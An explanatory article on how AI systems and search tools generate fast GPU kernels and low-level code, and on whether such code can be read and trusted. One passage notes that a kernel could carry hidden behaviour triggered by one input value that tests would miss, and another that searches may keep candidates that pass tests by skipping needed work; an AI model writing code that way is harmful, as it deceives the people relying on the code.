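# Speed versus readability in AI-generated low-level code

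## What are GPU kernels and other low-level routines, and what would it mean to read them?

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads on a graphics processing unit (GPU) run at once, each on its own part of the data. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in training and running large neural networks, so their speed determines much of the cost. They are one kind of low-level routine, a short piece of code, close to the instructions of a particular processor, that a larger program may call millions or billions of times. Other examples are the inner loop of a video decoder and the routine that encrypts a web connection. Specialists have long written such code by hand, in C or in assembly language, where a line usually stands for one processor instruction.

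Language models now write low-level code too. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reports that most frontier models pass most of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark of kernel writing, and that the kernels are getting both faster and more complex. Very fast low-level code is often hard to follow, and reading code is one of the usual ways programmers come to trust each other's work. How much people lose when they can't read the code depends on what they wanted from it.

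### From PyTorch to machine code

Most people who build neural networks write Python with PyTorch, a library whose operations act on whole tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions), and never write a kernel. PyTorch (2026) explains in a blog post about its compiler that, without fusion, three lines of PyTorch that multiply an input by weights, add a bias and apply the sigmoid function become three kernels. Each kernel reads its inputs from GPU memory and writes its result back, for a total of eight reads and writes of full tensors. The compiler can fuse the three into one kernel that reads three tensors and writes one. It writes that kernel in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code, and the multiplication, addition and sigmoid still appear on three consecutive lines.

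Programmers who want more control write kernels themselves in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++. Triton and CUDA both compile to PTX, NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set, which is designed for an abstract processor rather than a physical chip. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* shows a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, first in CUDA and then in PTX. The CUDA version computes a position, checks that it is within the list and adds the two numbers there. The PTX version has 22 instructions, of which one does the addition and most of the others fetch parameters, work out addresses and move data. Numbered registers such as `%r1` replace the variable name `index`.

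A second program, `ptxas`, then turns PTX into machine code for one generation of GPU. PTX is the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA publicly documents, as Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, point out, but NVIDIA's tools will print the machine code, known as SASS. The manual NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* gives both forms of a kernel that adds two integers. The core of it in PTX is four instructions: two loads from global memory, an addition and a store. The addition is written `add.s32 %r3, %r2, %r1`, which means that registers 2 and 1 are the numbers to add and register 3 takes the sum. The same stretch in SASS, without the hexadecimal encodings beside each line, is:

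```
LDG.E.SYS R2, [R2] ;
LDG.E.SYS R5, [R4] ;
IMAD.MOV.U32 R6, RZ, RZ, c[0x0][0x170] ;
MOV R7, c[0x0][0x174] ;
IADD3 R9, R2, R5, RZ ;
STG.E.SYS [R6], R9 ;
```

A patient reader can still match the two, but it takes work, even though this is about the smallest kernel there is. `R2` holds an address before the first line and a number after it. The third line copies half of an address with a multiply-and-add instruction, by multiplying zero by zero and adding the value to be copied. The two copying steps come between the loads and the addition that uses the loaded values.

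The machine code may not exist yet when someone reviews the program. An application can include PTX, which the GPU driver compiles on the user's machine, possibly for a chip released years after the application.

### How a GPU runs a kernel

A CUDA program begins on the CPU, which copies data into the GPU's memory and launches the kernel. A launch often starts millions of threads. The programmer groups them into blocks of equal size, and the blocks form a grid. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes the GPU as a set of streaming multiprocessors, each with its own arithmetic units and a small amount of very fast memory. All threads of a block run on the same multiprocessor. The blocks may run in any order, in parallel or one after another, so in general a block must not depend on another block's result.

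Inside a block, the hardware groups threads into warps of 32, which advance together. When an `if` sends half of a warp's threads down one branch and half down the other, the GPU runs one branch with the other half of the threads switched off, then does the reverse. The program is still correct, but part of the hardware is idle during each branch.

Three kinds of memory matter most. Each thread has its own private registers, which are the fastest place to keep a number. Each block has shared memory, a small on-chip scratchpad that all its threads can read and write. Global memory, the GPU's main memory, is large and accessible to every thread, but much slower than the other two. Much of the work of making a kernel fast is reducing how many times it fetches each number from global memory.

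Threads that use the same memory need a way to take turns. In an example from NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, each of the 128 threads in a block copies one number into shared memory, and then thread 0 adds up all 128. The kernel calls `__syncthreads()` between these two steps. This call is a barrier, a point that every thread in the block must reach before any can continue. Without it, thread 0 may read cells that other threads have not yet filled. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory cell, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. The sum may be right on one run and wrong on the next.

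### A matrix multiplication, line by line

Matrix multiplication is the central operation of neural networks. If A has M rows and K columns, and B has K rows and N columns, the product C has M rows and N columns. The number in row i and column j of C comes from multiplying row i of A by column j of B, entry by entry, and adding up the K products. Martínez and Sorensen give the plainest CUDA kernel for the job:

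```
__global__ void ker(int N, int K, float *A, float *B, float *C)
{
    int gid = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    int i = gid / N;
    int j = gid % N;
    float acc = 0.0;
    for (int l = 0; l < K; l++)
        acc += A[i * K + l] * B[l * N + j];
    C[i * N + j] = acc;
}
```

The word `__global__` marks the function as a kernel. Its arguments are two of the sizes and three pointers, which are the memory addresses where the matrices begin. Every thread runs the same code but computes a different `gid`, which is the block's number times the block's size, plus the thread's place in its block. The next two lines convert `gid` into a row and a column, by division and remainder. Suppose all three matrices are 64 by 64 and blocks have 1,024 threads. Thread 6 of block 1 gets `gid` 1,030, so it computes only the cell of C at row 16 and column 6.

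The thread then sets a running total, `acc`, to zero and loops over the K products. The index is `i * K + l` because memory is a single line of cells. To reach row i of A, the thread skips i full rows of K numbers each, then moves l places along. The last statement writes the total into C.

A few more lines, which run on the CPU, launch the kernel:

```
void matmul(int M, int N, int K, float *A, float *B, float *C) {
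    int nblks = M * N / 1024;
    ker<<<nblks, 1024>>>(N, K, A, B, C);
}
```

A reader who has got this far can say what the program computes, but its correctness depends on four conditions that the code doesn't state and that Martínez and Sorensen list. The matrices must already be in GPU memory, although CUDA uses the same type of pointer for CPU memory. The sizes passed to the program must match the actual matrices. The numbers must be stored row after row without gaps. M times N must be a multiple of 1,024. If C is 50 by 50, it has 2,500 cells, but dividing by 1,024 and rounding down gives only two blocks, whose 2,048 threads fill 2,048 cells. The last 452 cells keep whatever they held before, and no error message appears.

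The kernel is also slow. When the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, its threads together load each entry of A 4,096 times. Faster versions copy small tiles of the matrices into shared memory, reuse them many times and pass them to dedicated matrix hardware called tensor cores, which makes the code considerably harder to read.

### Programs that rewrite code, and the rounding problem

Programs were already generating fast code before language models. A compiler improves a program in a series of passes. Each pass goes through part of the program to collect information about it or transform it, according to the documentation of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework. An autotuner tries many settings of a routine, such as different block sizes, times each one and keeps the fastest. A superoptimizer searches over instruction sequences for the shortest or fastest one that does a given job.

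All of these are supposed to leave the result unchanged, but it is not obvious what counts as unchanged for fractional numbers. A computer stores such numbers to a fixed precision and rounds whatever does not fit. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 plus 1 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 a second time also changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218. A kernel that sums the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different answer without containing a mistake.

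### KernelBench

Much of the evidence on AI-written kernels comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse into one kernel, such as a convolution followed by two simpler steps. Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures. Each task consists of ordinary PyTorch code and a function that generates inputs of a fixed shape. The model must return a replacement that computes the same thing faster, and it may choose which operations to replace and which language to write in.

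No model answer exists to compare with. The PyTorch code serves as the reference implementation, the simple version that defines the right result. The benchmark's harness, the program that runs and times each submission, feeds five random inputs to both versions and accepts the new one if the outputs agree within a tolerance. It then divides PyTorch's running time by the new kernel's to get the speedup. The overall score for N tasks is:

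$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

fast_p is the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If a model writes correct kernels for 60 out of 100 tasks, and 25 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch and 5 are more than twice as fast, its fast_0 is 60%, its fast_1 is 25% and its fast_2 is 5%. An incorrect kernel never counts, however fast it is, and a kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed does not count towards fast_1.

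In February 2025 the best models matched ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. By 2026 attention had shifted from whether models could write working kernels to how fast those kernels ran. But *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that models still seldom beat the baseline when the bottleneck is arithmetic rather than memory traffic.

"Correct" here means correct for the input shapes tested. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the blog post that introduced the benchmark, explains that the designers fixed these shapes on purpose because they wanted specialised kernels rather than general ones. That is reasonable, but it can hide errors. Martínez and Sorensen note that the first task, a square matrix multiplication, is tested only on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. The number of cells in such a matrix is a multiple of 1,024, so the test would never reveal that the naive kernel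 leaves cells unfilled when the number is not.

### Four reasons to read code

The most obvious reason to read a routine is to know what it computes. This is hard even in short kernels, because the mistakes are small and sit in the indexing. Vu and Tan describe a kernel in the FlagGems library that was supposed to normalise a tensor along whichever axis the caller named, but always used the last one. If the caller named a different axis, the kernel did the right arithmetic on the wrong numbers. A reader could catch this only by working out what each index pointed at.

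Reading the code may or may not show why it is fast. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary one. PyTorch's version builds the whole diagonal matrix and does the full multiplication. Several models produced kernels that only scale each row of the ordinary matrix by one number, which gives the same result. The Stanford lab reports a speedup of more than 12 times from a kernel with a single line of arithmetic, and a reader can see from that line that the kernel saves time by skipping the full multiplication.

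Swapping the roles of `i` and `j` in the naive kernel assigns neighbouring threads to neighbouring rows instead of neighbouring columns. C comes out the same, but the threads of a warp now read entries of A that lie far apart, and the GPU fetches global memory in pieces of 32 bytes. NVIDIA calculates that, for such a pattern, the hardware moves 1,024 bytes to deliver 128 useful ones, whereas adjacent reads would waste none. The source code doesn't show this waste, so engineers usually find it with a profiler, a tool that measures where a running program spends its time.

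Other readers want to change the code without breaking it. This matters more for kernels than for most software, because engineers rewrite the same few dozen operations for each new GPU generation, number format and pattern of use, as Vu and Tan describe. They must know the code's unstated assumptions. In the launch function above, for example, 1,024 appears twice, and changing only the second to 512 leaves half of C unwritten. A guarantee that the present version is correct does not identify these assumptions. In their own project, Martínez and Sorensen kept a human review for kernels that had already passed a machine-checked proof, partly to make the code more readable and easier to maintain.

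The last reason is to rule out hidden behaviour. A kernel could do its job on almost every input but also check for one particular value that triggers something else. Martínez and Sorensen call this trivial to write, and random tests would almost certainly miss the value. Anyone who knew what a kernel does on every possible input, and to every memory cell it touches, would know about such behaviour. But when people say they understand a routine, they usually mean only that it does the right thing on the inputs they have in mind. A search for hidden behaviour has to cover all the other inputs too, so it must account for every branch and every write. That takes a minute for the naive kernel, because it has no `if`, its loop runs K times whatever the matrices contain, and it writes nothing to global memory except one cell of C.

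## How do machines search for faster code, and what do they hand over?

The naive matrix kernel takes only a minute to check, partly because its lines follow the order in which a person would explain the calculation. Search programs generate candidate programs, discard those that give wrong results and keep the fastest of the rest, whether or not their lines follow such an order. Depending on the method, the result may be four instructions that a person can check by hand, an unread kernel in a familiar language, or a binary file of compiler settings.

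### Superoptimizers

In 1987 Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that tries every sequence of instructions from a chosen list. It starts with sequences of length one, then goes on to length two and so on, until it finds one that computes the same function as the code it was given. The main example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler turned it into nine instructions, and Massalin reckoned that clever programmers could manage six. The search found four, for the Motorola 68020 processor:

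```
add.l  d0, d0
subx.l d1, d1
negx.l d0
addx.l d1, d1
```

The number x starts in register `d0` and the answer ends up in `d1`. The code uses the carry flag, a single bit that records whether an addition overflowed or a subtraction had to borrow, instead of comparing x with zero. The first line doubles x, which pushes its sign bit into the carry, so the carry is 1 if x was negative. The second line subtracts both `d1` and the carry from `d1`, which leaves −1 for a negative x and 0 otherwise, whatever `d1` held before. The third computes 0 minus `d0` minus the carry, which sets the carry unless x was zero. The last line doubles `d1` and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

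Massalin's first version compared programs by their logical formulas. It tested about 40 programs a second, which was too slow to search for programs longer than three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on test inputs. For signum these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1,024 to 1,024. Most wrong candidates fail on the first or second input, so this version could test 50,000 a second and find programs 12 instructions long in several hours. But those tests cover only 2,049 of the more than four billion 32-bit numbers, so Massalin also read the programs that passed. They were between 4 and 13 instructions long, and Massalin had yet to find a wrong one.

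Trying everything stops being practical soon after that. STOKE, the system that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, built for ordinary 64-bit PC processors, makes random changes instead. It swaps two instructions, say, or replaces one instruction or one of its operands. Each candidate R gets a cost relative to the original program T:

$$c(R;T) = \text{eq}(R;T) + \text{perf}(R;T)$$

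The eq term counts how many output bits differ from the original's over a set of test inputs, with penalties for crashes. The perf term estimates running time from the typical delay of each instruction. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and it accepts a change from R to a worse program R* with probability

$$e^{-\beta\,(c(R^*) - c(R))}$$

With β at 0.1, the value the team used, the search has a 37% chance of accepting a change that raises the cost by 10 and a less than 1% chance of accepting one that raises it by 50. Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a program that no single small change would improve. Even so, small changes to compiled code rarely lead to a different algorithm, so STOKE also runs searches that start from random instructions and ignore speed until they find a correct program.

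Tests come first because they are fast. STOKE could run nearly 500,000 test cases a second, but well under 100 full comparisons between a candidate and the original program. Only a candidate that passes every test goes to a validator, which converts both programs into formulas and uses a theorem prover to check whether any starting state would make their outputs differ. Any such state becomes a new test case.

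On a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, STOKE produced 11 instructions. In the team's own measurements, they ran 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's fully optimised output and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten assembly. The compiler had split one large multiplication into four, while STOKE found a single instruction to do it. Another of the 11, `mov edx, edx`, clears the upper 32 bits of the full register on this processor, which the answer depends on, though it looks like a useless copy of a register to itself. STOKE's user gets the code and the validator's finding that it matches the original on every input. With that finding, someone who only wants to run the routine doesn't need to read the code, but someone who has to change it does. The method works only on code without loops.

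### AlphaDev and the missing instruction

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that searches with a trained neural network instead of random changes. AlphaDev treats writing an assembly program as a game in which each move adds one instruction. The network guides the choice of moves, and the reward depends on how many test inputs the program sorts correctly and on how short or fast it is. The best known program for sorting three numbers had 18 instructions. AlphaDev found one with 17, and an exhaustive search of about 10³² programs later confirmed that nothing shorter exists.

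The saving comes from a step in the middle of the sort. The standard method uses comparators, each of which puts two values in order. The first comparator orders B and C, and the other two turn A, B and C into three outputs, the smallest of which is min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's program computes min(A, B) instead, which is valid because B is already no larger than C. The other two outputs, max(min(A, C), B) and max(A, C), are unchanged.

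If B and C arrive in the wrong order, the shortcut loses data. With A = 5, B = 9 and C = 2, it returns 5, 9 and 5, replacing the 2 with a second 5. The instructions in this step don't show that B and C must already be in the right order, so a reader has to know what ran before it.

In this case people recovered the reason. The search returned only assembly, which the team translated back into C++ for LLVM's standard library. The library's source has a short function for ordering three values, with a comment above it stating that the second and third must already be in order. Mankowitz and colleagues measured improvements of up to 70% on sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% on sequences of more than 250,000.

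### Autotuners and a file of compiler settings

An ordinary autotuner produces a short, readable result, such as a block size of 256. A reader may not know why 256 was faster than 512, but the setting has a name and a documented meaning.

CompileIQ, which NVIDIA released with version 13.3 of its CUDA tools in 2026, tunes the compiler itself by searching over internal choices that no public option exposes, including how to assign registers and order instructions. It uses an evolutionary search that starts with a population of configurations, compiles and scores the kernel with each one, keeps the best, and combines and mutates them to make the next generation. NVIDIA's sample script uses a population of 32 and runs for 20 generations.

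The search produces an advanced controls file for the compiler to read. In the sample script, each configuration is a string of hexadecimal digits that the script writes to disk as raw bytes, and NVIDIA's *Tuning NVCC for your CUDA kernel* saves the winner as a `.bin` file. The search selects configurations by their scores alone, so the file doesn't explain why its settings are faster. NVIDIA explains that the machine code may change but the kernel source does not, so a reviewer who compares the old and new source files will see no difference. The sample script doesn't compare outputs. Its scoring function returns only a running time, which is reasonable if every combination of settings preserves the program's meaning.

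NVIDIA also offers ready-made control files for common workloads, so some users won't run a search. There is little evidence on how much the method improves performance. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's announcement reports that Meta achieved improvements of up to 15% on two collections of kernels, and cites a conference talk.

### Language models as the source of candidates

A language model can write a whole kernel at once and use the error messages when it tries again. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods, including GEAK, which runs this process as a kind of evolution. In the paper's set-up, the model wrote four candidates per round, and the five best so far went into the next prompt as examples.

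This feedback mostly helps the model fix incorrect kernels. Over GEAK's rounds, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup of the correct kernels fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times PyTorch's speed. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the kernels fixed in later rounds, which were slower than those that were correct from the start. An error message points to a particular fault, but a slow running time doesn't show which other way of dividing up the work would be better. In one case, the first correct kernel came on the third attempt and ran about 13 times slower than PyTorch (0.076 times its speed).

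Coding agents add a profiler and more freedom to plan. At a kernel-writing contest at the MLSys 2026 conference, a University of Washington team won three awards from a field of 245 submissions, including first place in one track for a kernel written with no human direction. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT 5.5, first wrote a correct Triton version, then translated it to CUDA, then profiled and revised it. In the entry with human direction, the people mostly typed single sentences such as "try warp specialization" and never opened the kernel source. The contest's organisers judged the speed and correctness, but the account of who wrote what is the team's own. The team has published all the kernels in languages that specialists can read, though winning didn't require anyone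 to read them.

In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a Triton kernel and asked for PTX instead of code in a readable language, bypassing the Triton compiler. A test environment assembles each attempt, runs it on random inputs chosen to provoke overflow and rounding errors, and times it. The model uses the profiler's output to plan changes, several copies of the model each write a revision, and the best version that passes the tests starts the next round.

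By the team's own figures, the new code for 22 kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton code the team had first tuned for the same GPU. Simple functions that process each number separately ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. The largest gain was on a matrix multiplication with weights stored as single bits, where the new code unpacks the bits directly into the form the tensor cores need. Ordinary 16-bit matrix multiplication matched Triton on two GPUs and ran at 0.83 times its speed on the third.

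This PTX is hard to read even by PTX standards. Across the kernels, the model used more than 100 instruction variants that didn't appear in the Triton compiler's own output. The model could find the largest of several fractional numbers with an integer instruction by first rearranging their bits so that integer order matched numerical order. Massalin's search relied on similar tricks, but in programs of a dozen instructions. Costa and colleagues also tried accepting only kernels that an existing verifier could prove equivalent to the Triton source. On NVIDIA's B200 GPU, the best proven matrix multiplication ran at 0.24 times Triton's speed, while the best one that had only passed tests ran at 1.03 times Triton's speed.

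### Where the ability stands in late 2026

Results depend heavily on the kind of task. *KernelBenchX* has 176 tasks in 15 categories. These are its averages over four of the five methods, leaving out one that almost never produced code that compiled:

| Category | Compiles (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 72.2 | 40.3 |
| Activation | 70.0 | 32.5 |
| Matrix multiplication | 60.0 | 15.0 |
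| Fusion | 43.8 | 10.8 |
| Quantization | 41.7 | 0.0 |

All five methods failed on 72% of the fusion tasks. All 30 attempts at quantization tasks, which store numbers in very few bits and convert them back, also failed. One failed fusion kernel was meant to apply the exponential function to a list of numbers and average the results. GPU code often pads a list with zeros to reach a round length, which doesn't change the sum. But this kernel padded the list before taking the exponential, so each added zero became a 1. If it padded 1,000 numbers to 1,024, the total would be too large by 24. Such mistakes are hard to spot because each line looks right on its own and the error disappears whenever the list needs no padding.

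Of the kernels that gave correct results, 46.6% were slower than ordinary PyTorch. However, these figures are for older models. Two of the methods used DeepSeek-V3.2, which was no longer among the most capable models by late 2026.

Newer agents get more kernels right. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 210 operations. The model produced a correct kernel for 41% of them in a single attempt, and for 87% when it worked as an agent that could run and revise its code. The agent's kernels averaged only 0.78 times the speed of the existing code, and about half the speed when compared with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library. Skill on NVIDIA hardware also transferred poorly. One specialised agent fell from 87% correct on an NVIDIA GPU to 25% on a chip from another maker, Iluvatar CoreX.

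Generated code has become faster with each generation of models. On the same 16-bit matrix multiplication and with the same budget, Costa and colleagues got 0.73 times Triton's speed from GPT-5.4, 0.87 from GPT-5.5, 0.97 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.00 from GPT-6 Astra. Triton is a strong baseline for this task, so matching it means more than matching plain PyTorch would. The harder kernels each cost roughly $5 to $12 in model use, while Triton compiles in milliseconds.

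### Nobody reads compiler output either

Most software runs on machine code that no person has looked at. One could keep the Triton source for people to read and treat the model as another compiler. Costa and colleagues have some evidence for this view. They gave their system randomly generated kernels of about 150 lines that implement no known algorithm, and it produced correct PTX for every one. When they named a kernel after a common function, ReLU, and wrote comments asking for a different one, GELU, the model ignored both and translated what the code did, as a compiler would.

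But people trust compiled code because the same compiler has already processed millions of other programs. When it gets one wrong, somebody may notice and report it, and the fix then protects everyone who uses the compiler afterwards. Compilers still have bugs, and Costa and colleagues cite LLVM and XLA, a compiler for machine learning, as examples of how hard it is to maintain a large set of optimisations without introducing errors.

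A newly generated kernel has no history, and finding a mistake in it doesn't repair the next kernel, which may not even resemble it. When the team ran the same convolution through their system five times, the best results ranged from 1.71 to 2.23 times Triton's speed. A conventional compiler given the same source and settings should produce the same program each time.

The model and its tests together also form a system that could, to some extent, build up a record of its own. That record would become less useful with each change of model, though, and models change every few months. A compiler applies transformations that its engineers believe to be safe, whereas a search takes many candidates of unknown quality and keeps the fastest one that passes the tests. If a candidate is faster because it leaves out necessary work that the tests don't check, the search will choose it over a correct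 one. CompileIQ falls between the two. Engineers wrote every transformation it can switch on, but the winning combination may be one that hardly anyone has run before.

Kernels that do well in isolated tests can also crash or slow down a full model. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM4LLM* how a kernel can read past the end of its data and still pass. In a small test program, the neighbouring memory usually belongs to the same program, so the bad read returns some value without causing an error. Inside a full model, the same read can reach memory the program isn't allowed to access and stop the run. They also found a convolution kernel that was much faster than the original when tested alone but slowed the whole model down. The test had made both versions fetch their data from slow memory, whereas in the model the previous layer had just left that data in fast memory.

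A single routine can still earn the kind of trust that a compiler has if enough people use it, because heavy use gives mistakes many chances to show up. AlphaDev's sorting code was reviewed and added to a library that millions of people use, and Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call it trillions of times a day. Much AI-written code is moving toward narrower use, and code written for a single deployment has only that deployment's users to find its mistakes. Kamahori and colleagues have since built a system that writes all the software for running a language model, fitted to one model, one type of hardware and one pattern of use. They report speedups of 1.69 to 6.27 times on unusual set-ups that general-purpose software serves badly.

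## Can fast code be kept in a readable language?

When a routine has few users, more of the checking falls to its readers, whose job would be easier if programmers could get full speed from a language that keeps the calculation easy to read. In *Decoupling Algorithms from Schedules for Easy Optimization of Image Processing Pipelines*, Ragan-Kelley, Adams and colleagues (2012) argued that with existing tools, fast image code required "sacrificing readability, portability, and modularity". They said this was because programs mixed the definition of the result with decisions about the order of the work, where to keep intermediate values and what to run in parallel. They called those decisions the schedule and designed a language, Halide, in which the programmer writes the schedule separately from the definition of the result.

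### Halide's blur

A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square centred on it. A horizontal pass averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours, and a vertical pass then averages three of those results. Ragan-Kelley, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Halide*, give a short program for this. With its variables renamed, the core is:

```
// Algorithm: what to compute
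across(c, r) = (img(c-1, r) + img(c, r) + img(c+1, r)) / 3;
blur(c, r) = (across(c, r-1) + across(c, r) + across(c, r+1)) / 3;

// Schedule: how to compute it
blur.tile(c, r, ci, ri, 256, 32).vectorize(ci, 8).parallel(r);
across.compute_at(blur, c).vectorize(c, 8);
```

The algorithm has no loops and allocates no memory. The schedule cuts the output into tiles 256 pixels wide and 32 high, handles eight pixels per instruction and spreads the rows of tiles over the processor's cores. The `compute_at` call makes the program calculate the horizontal averages one tile at a time, just before the vertical pass needs them, so they are still in fast cache memory. Each tile needs 34 rows of horizontal averages to produce 32 rows of output. Neighbouring tiles therefore repeat about 6% of the horizontal pass, but the program avoids many accesses to main memory.

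On a quad-core Intel processor, plain C++ with two ordinary loops took 6.5 milliseconds per megapixel. Hand-tuned C++ took 0.30 and Halide 0.29.

The hand-tuned C++ implements the same choices as the schedule, but mixes them with the arithmetic in one set of nested loops. To divide by three, it multiplies by 21,846 and keeps the upper 16 bits of the product, which works because 21,846 is almost exactly a third of 65,536. But the multiplication instruction treats its inputs as signed 16-bit numbers, so any sum above 32,767 becomes negative. Three neighbouring pixels of 20,000 should average 20,000, but the tuned code's first pass returns 63,690. The tuned and plain versions agree for pixel values up to 10,922, so testing on ordinary 8-bit photographs would not expose the error. The tuned code also assumes that the image's width is a multiple of 256 and its height a multiple of 32, but neither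 condition is stated in the code.

The approach also worked on larger programs. Adobe's version of a photo filter with 99 stages was 262 lines of C++ and took several months to develop. One person wrote a Halide version in a day, with 62 lines of algorithm and 11 of schedule, and it ran 2.3 times as fast. With a different schedule of 9 lines, the same algorithm ran on a GPU. Halide did less well on Fourier transforms, beating an established library on small sizes but not on larger ones.

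Ragan-Kelley and colleagues measured simplicity in lines of code and hours of work, and did not test whether readers found mistakes sooner. A schedule is short, but readers can't tell from it why 256 by 32 is a good tile size. Two professional Halide developers needed about an hour of trial and error to schedule each of three programs they had never scheduled before.

In Halide, no schedule is supposed to change the result. *Formal Semantics for the Halide Language* (Reinking, Bernstein and Ragan-Kelley, 2022) proves this for the core of the language. The proof is difficult because a schedule can add computation as well as reorder it. If a user asks for six values of a function and the schedule works in groups of four, the program computes eight values, and the last two may be garbage. The theorem guarantees only the six requested values, and it makes exceptions for algorithms that contain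 errors and for programs that stop at a failed safety check. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that implements the language. The same work uncovered several bugs in the real Halide system, which the team fixed.

### Exo and checked rewrites

TVM, a compiler for neural networks, adopted the same separation, generating kernels from formulas on tensors. Exo starts from an ordinary program with loops. The programmer improves it one rewrite at a time, and Exo rejects any rewrite it can't show is safe. For example, it swaps two statements only if their effects don't depend on the order. To use a special hardware instruction, the programmer first describes in plain code what the instruction does. Exo then replaces a block of the program with the instruction if the block matches the description, but this check can't catch errors in the description itself.

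Exo was designed for processors that keep up the appearance of running one step after another. GPUs don't, and Akeley, Ikarashi and Ragan-Kelley (2026), in *Exo-GPU*, extended the method to them. If $p_1$ is the simple program and $p_N$ the fast one, the whole argument is a chain:

$$\text{seq}[p_1] \equiv \text{seq}[p_2] \equiv \dots \equiv \text{seq}[p_N] \equiv \text{par}[p_N]$$

Here seq[p] is what a program does when it runs one step at a time, and par[p] is what it does when many threads run it at once. Exo has more than 60 rewrites, which establish every link except the last. For the last link, Exo-GPU runs the fast program on a simulated machine that stores each variable's history of reads and writes instead of its value, and reports any access that the barriers leave unordered.

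People can therefore read even the parallel program from top to bottom. This fragment, for 32 threads, shows the difference from CUDA:

```
for t in cuda_threads(0, 32, unit=cuda_thread):
    held = A[t]
for t in cuda_threads(0, 32, unit=cuda_thread):
    B[t] = held
```

Read as an ordinary program, the fragment leaves A[31] in `held` after the first loop, then writes that value into every cell of B. Equivalent CUDA code would copy A into B, because each thread has its own `held`. Exo-GPU rejects the fragment, and a programmer who wants a copy must give `held` 32 cells and write `held[t]`.

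On NVIDIA's H100, the team's matrix multiplications reached more than 80% of the chip's theoretical peak on large matrices. They ran about as fast as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, and sometimes faster. For multiplying a matrix by a single vector, cuBLAS was almost always faster.

The chain has gaps. Exo couldn't prove two of the rewrites in the matrix multiplication, so the team marked them unsafe and vouched for them itself. The check on the parallel program covers only the matrix sizes someone runs it on, and takes 2 seconds for size 1,024 and 128 seconds for size 4,096. It also relies on the team's understanding of NVIDIA's documentation rather than on a formal definition of CUDA. Exo-GPU doesn't yet support the tensor cores of Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100's. Someone who accepts these conditions can still learn what the kernel computes by reading only $p_1$.

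### Working in tiles

Tile languages give the programmer less control but require less detail. In plain CUDA, a programmer who wants to use the tensor cores must arrange the data across a group of cooperating threads. The size of that group has grown from 8 threads on NVIDIA's Volta chips to 32 on Ampere and 128 on Hopper, according to the slides *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026). In a tile language, the programmer divides the work into blocks and the data into tiles, and the compiler maps both onto threads. Triton brought this approach to GPUs, and NVIDIA followed with CUDA Tile, whose Python version is cuTile.

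NVIDIA gives a matrix multiplication in cuTile. With plainer variable names, and without comments and type labels, the kernel is:

```
@ct.kernel
def matmul(A, B, C, height, width, depth):
    r, c = swizzle_2d(M, N, height, width, GROUP_SIZE_M)
    steps = ct.num_tiles(A, axis=1, shape=(height, depth))
    total = ct.full((height, width), 0, dtype=ct.float32)
    for s in range(steps):
        a_tile = ct.load(A, index=(r, s), shape=(height, depth))
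        b_tile = ct.load(B, index=(s, c), shape=(depth, width))
        total = ct.mma(a_tile, b_tile, total)
    ct.store(C, index=(r, c), tile=total)
```

This kernel follows the naive CUDA kernel almost line for line. Both find a position in C, set a total to zero, loop along K and store the result. In the naive kernel, the position is one cell and the total is one number, while in this one each block handles a whole tile of C, `height` rows by `width` columns. The expression `A[i * K + l]`, which implicitly assumes how the matrix is laid out in memory, is replaced by a request for tile (r, s) of A. Threads, shared memory and barriers don't appear in the code, although the machine code depends on all of them.

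The tile version also does much less redundant loading. With 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and tiles 128 columns wide, 32 blocks load each entry of A, compared with 4,096 threads in the naive kernel.

Tile code is not always shorter. In another NVIDIA example, which adds two lists in C++, the thread-level kernel needs little more than an index, a bounds check and an addition, while the tile version has to attach a size to each of three arrays and divide each into tiles before adding.

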